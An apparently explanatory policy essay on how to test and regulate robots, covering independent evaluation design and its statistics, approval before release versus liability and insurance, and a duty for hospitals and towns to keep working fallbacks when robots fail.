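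Factories and hospitals have no equivalent public record of how often their robots need help. For workplace robots, the American regulator OSHA has long relied on employers' general duty to prevent recognised hazards. In June 2026, Beijing launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a lifelong identity, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). This identity could help investigators link an accident to earlier repairs or a previous owner, if owners record the repairs.

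### What an independent test should report

A useful test would report the robot's success rate in unfamiliar places, its success rate at untrained tasks, how much help it needs per hour, and its worst failures. None of the evaluations in the table reports all four.

| Evaluation | Who produced the results | Unfamiliar places | Untrained tasks | Help per hour | Worst failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
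| Figure's 30 homes | Maker | Yes | No | No | No |
| Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.7 | Maker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *LIBERO-Plus* | Outside researchers | Altered scenes in simulation | No | No | No |
| Amazon's check of Vulcan | Maker | No | No | No | Rates of defects and damage |
| California's vehicle reports | Companies, for a regulator | Not separately | No | Only some stops | Crashes and blocked emergency crews |

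To test unfamiliar places properly, the tester should choose the sites after the maker has frozen the software. Visiting many homes matters more than making many attempts in each, because attempts in one home share the same furniture and light. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. For *m* attempts in each home,

effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

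If ρ, the correlation between outcomes in the same home, is 0.2, 300 attempts spread over 30 homes give about as much information as 107 independent attempts. Spreading them over 100 homes raises that number to about 214. For a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, this reduces the margin of error from about 7.6 percentage points to 5.4.

For tasks the robot wasn't trained on, the tester should keep the task list secret until the day of the test, then ask the maker for the most similar examples in the training data. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the robot combined skills or copied a recording, which was the question in the dispute over the air fryer. The tester should report results separately for new objects, new combinations of familiar steps and new movements.

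The count of interventions should include remote help and record how many minutes people spent on it, so that companies have no reason to hide help by moving it to a call centre. It should also include, in a separate column, requests that the robot withdrew before anyone answered.

An average success rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. Two kitchen robots might both succeed 99% of the time, but one drops a towel when it fails and the other drops a pan of hot oil. The report should describe each serious failure, what the robot was doing at the time and whether it detected the failure.

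Ordinary tests are too short to detect rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 hours, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without such an injury. Even 100 robots running day and night would take more than four months to complete those hours. Tests before release can therefore find common faults, but regulators also need reports from robots in use to find rare ones.

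Testers should report the software version with each result. Repeating a full test after every monthly update would cost too much, so the tester could rerun a short set of old tasks to catch lost skills. The tester could also add a few new tasks so that the maker can't train for the test. An update that adds a dangerous task, such as carrying hot soup, should require a full test of that task.

### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards

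People who favour approval before release argue that compensation comes too late for someone a robot has crushed. They also point out that bystanders didn't agree to the risk, and that a small company may have no money left to pay claims. If a start-up with $2 million causes $20 million of harm, it can lose only a tenth of that amount in court. Compulsory insurance would solve much of the problem of unpaid claims.

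Their opponents trust liability and insurance more. An insurer can charge careless firms more, or require a hospital to mark parking bays for its robots before insuring them. It can also change its terms faster than a legislature can change the law. Delaying approval can also do harm, because porters continue to suffer back injuries that a robot would have prevented.

Approval can also favour large firms. The first 500,000 test miles that California requires for heavy trucks would take 10,000 hours at an average of 50 miles per hour. A company with five test trucks, each driving 40 hours a week, would need 50 weeks, while one with 50 trucks would need five. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that removing the double assessment of AI in machinery saves a typical smaller firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Spread over 50 robots, that is €12,000 each, but over 50,000 robots it is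 €12. That figure is an industry lobby's maximum, but a fixed approval cost is still higher per robot for small producers.

Insurance does not work well when a robot is new, because the insurer has no record from which to set a price. It also works poorly when each person is harmed only slightly or the harm is hard to trace. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco blackout, a patient's family would struggle to prove what difference the delay made. Insurers would benefit from the same independent tests and intervention reports that regulators need.

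The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for some robots than for others. A napkin-folding arm behind a fence endangers almost nobody, and a buyer who dislikes its work can return it. A heavy humanoid in a nursing home could fall on a resident who can't step aside. It makes sense to require an outside test of how such humanoids stop, fall and detect people. Regulators could then allow a small number into a few nursing homes, with operators reporting every serious failure. Public funding for the tests, or a fee that rises with sales, would reduce the disadvantage for small firms.

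### A duty to keep a fallback

Safety approval wouldn't help a town if its delivery robots stopped safely but didn't restart. Essential services already have duties to prepare for this kind of failure. Hospitals keep emergency generators and test them. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated operators in areas such as health, transport and drinking water to plan how they would continue or restore service after a disruption.

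Governments could apply the same principle to robots by setting a minimum service that must continue without them. For example, a hospital might have to deliver urgent blood and medicines within 15 minutes with every robot switched off. The duty should depend on what people would lose if the robots stopped, and how soon, not on the share of deliveries that robots make.

Many organisations will buy robots because they can't find workers, so a law that required a remote town to keep a full reserve of drivers might leave it without any deliveries. Instead of keeping idle staff as a fallback, the town could store a week's food locally and make an agreement with drivers in the next town. This would cover most outages at a much lower cost. A hospital ward could likewise keep a day's supply of common medicines and have one porter carry the rest.

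A regulator could check that a hospital's fallback still works by requiring the hospital to switch off its robots for one announced shift a year and publish how many urgent deliveries arrived on time. The hospital could restart the robots if a patient was at risk. If only half the urgent deliveries arrived on time, the hospital would have to improve its fallback before buying more robots.
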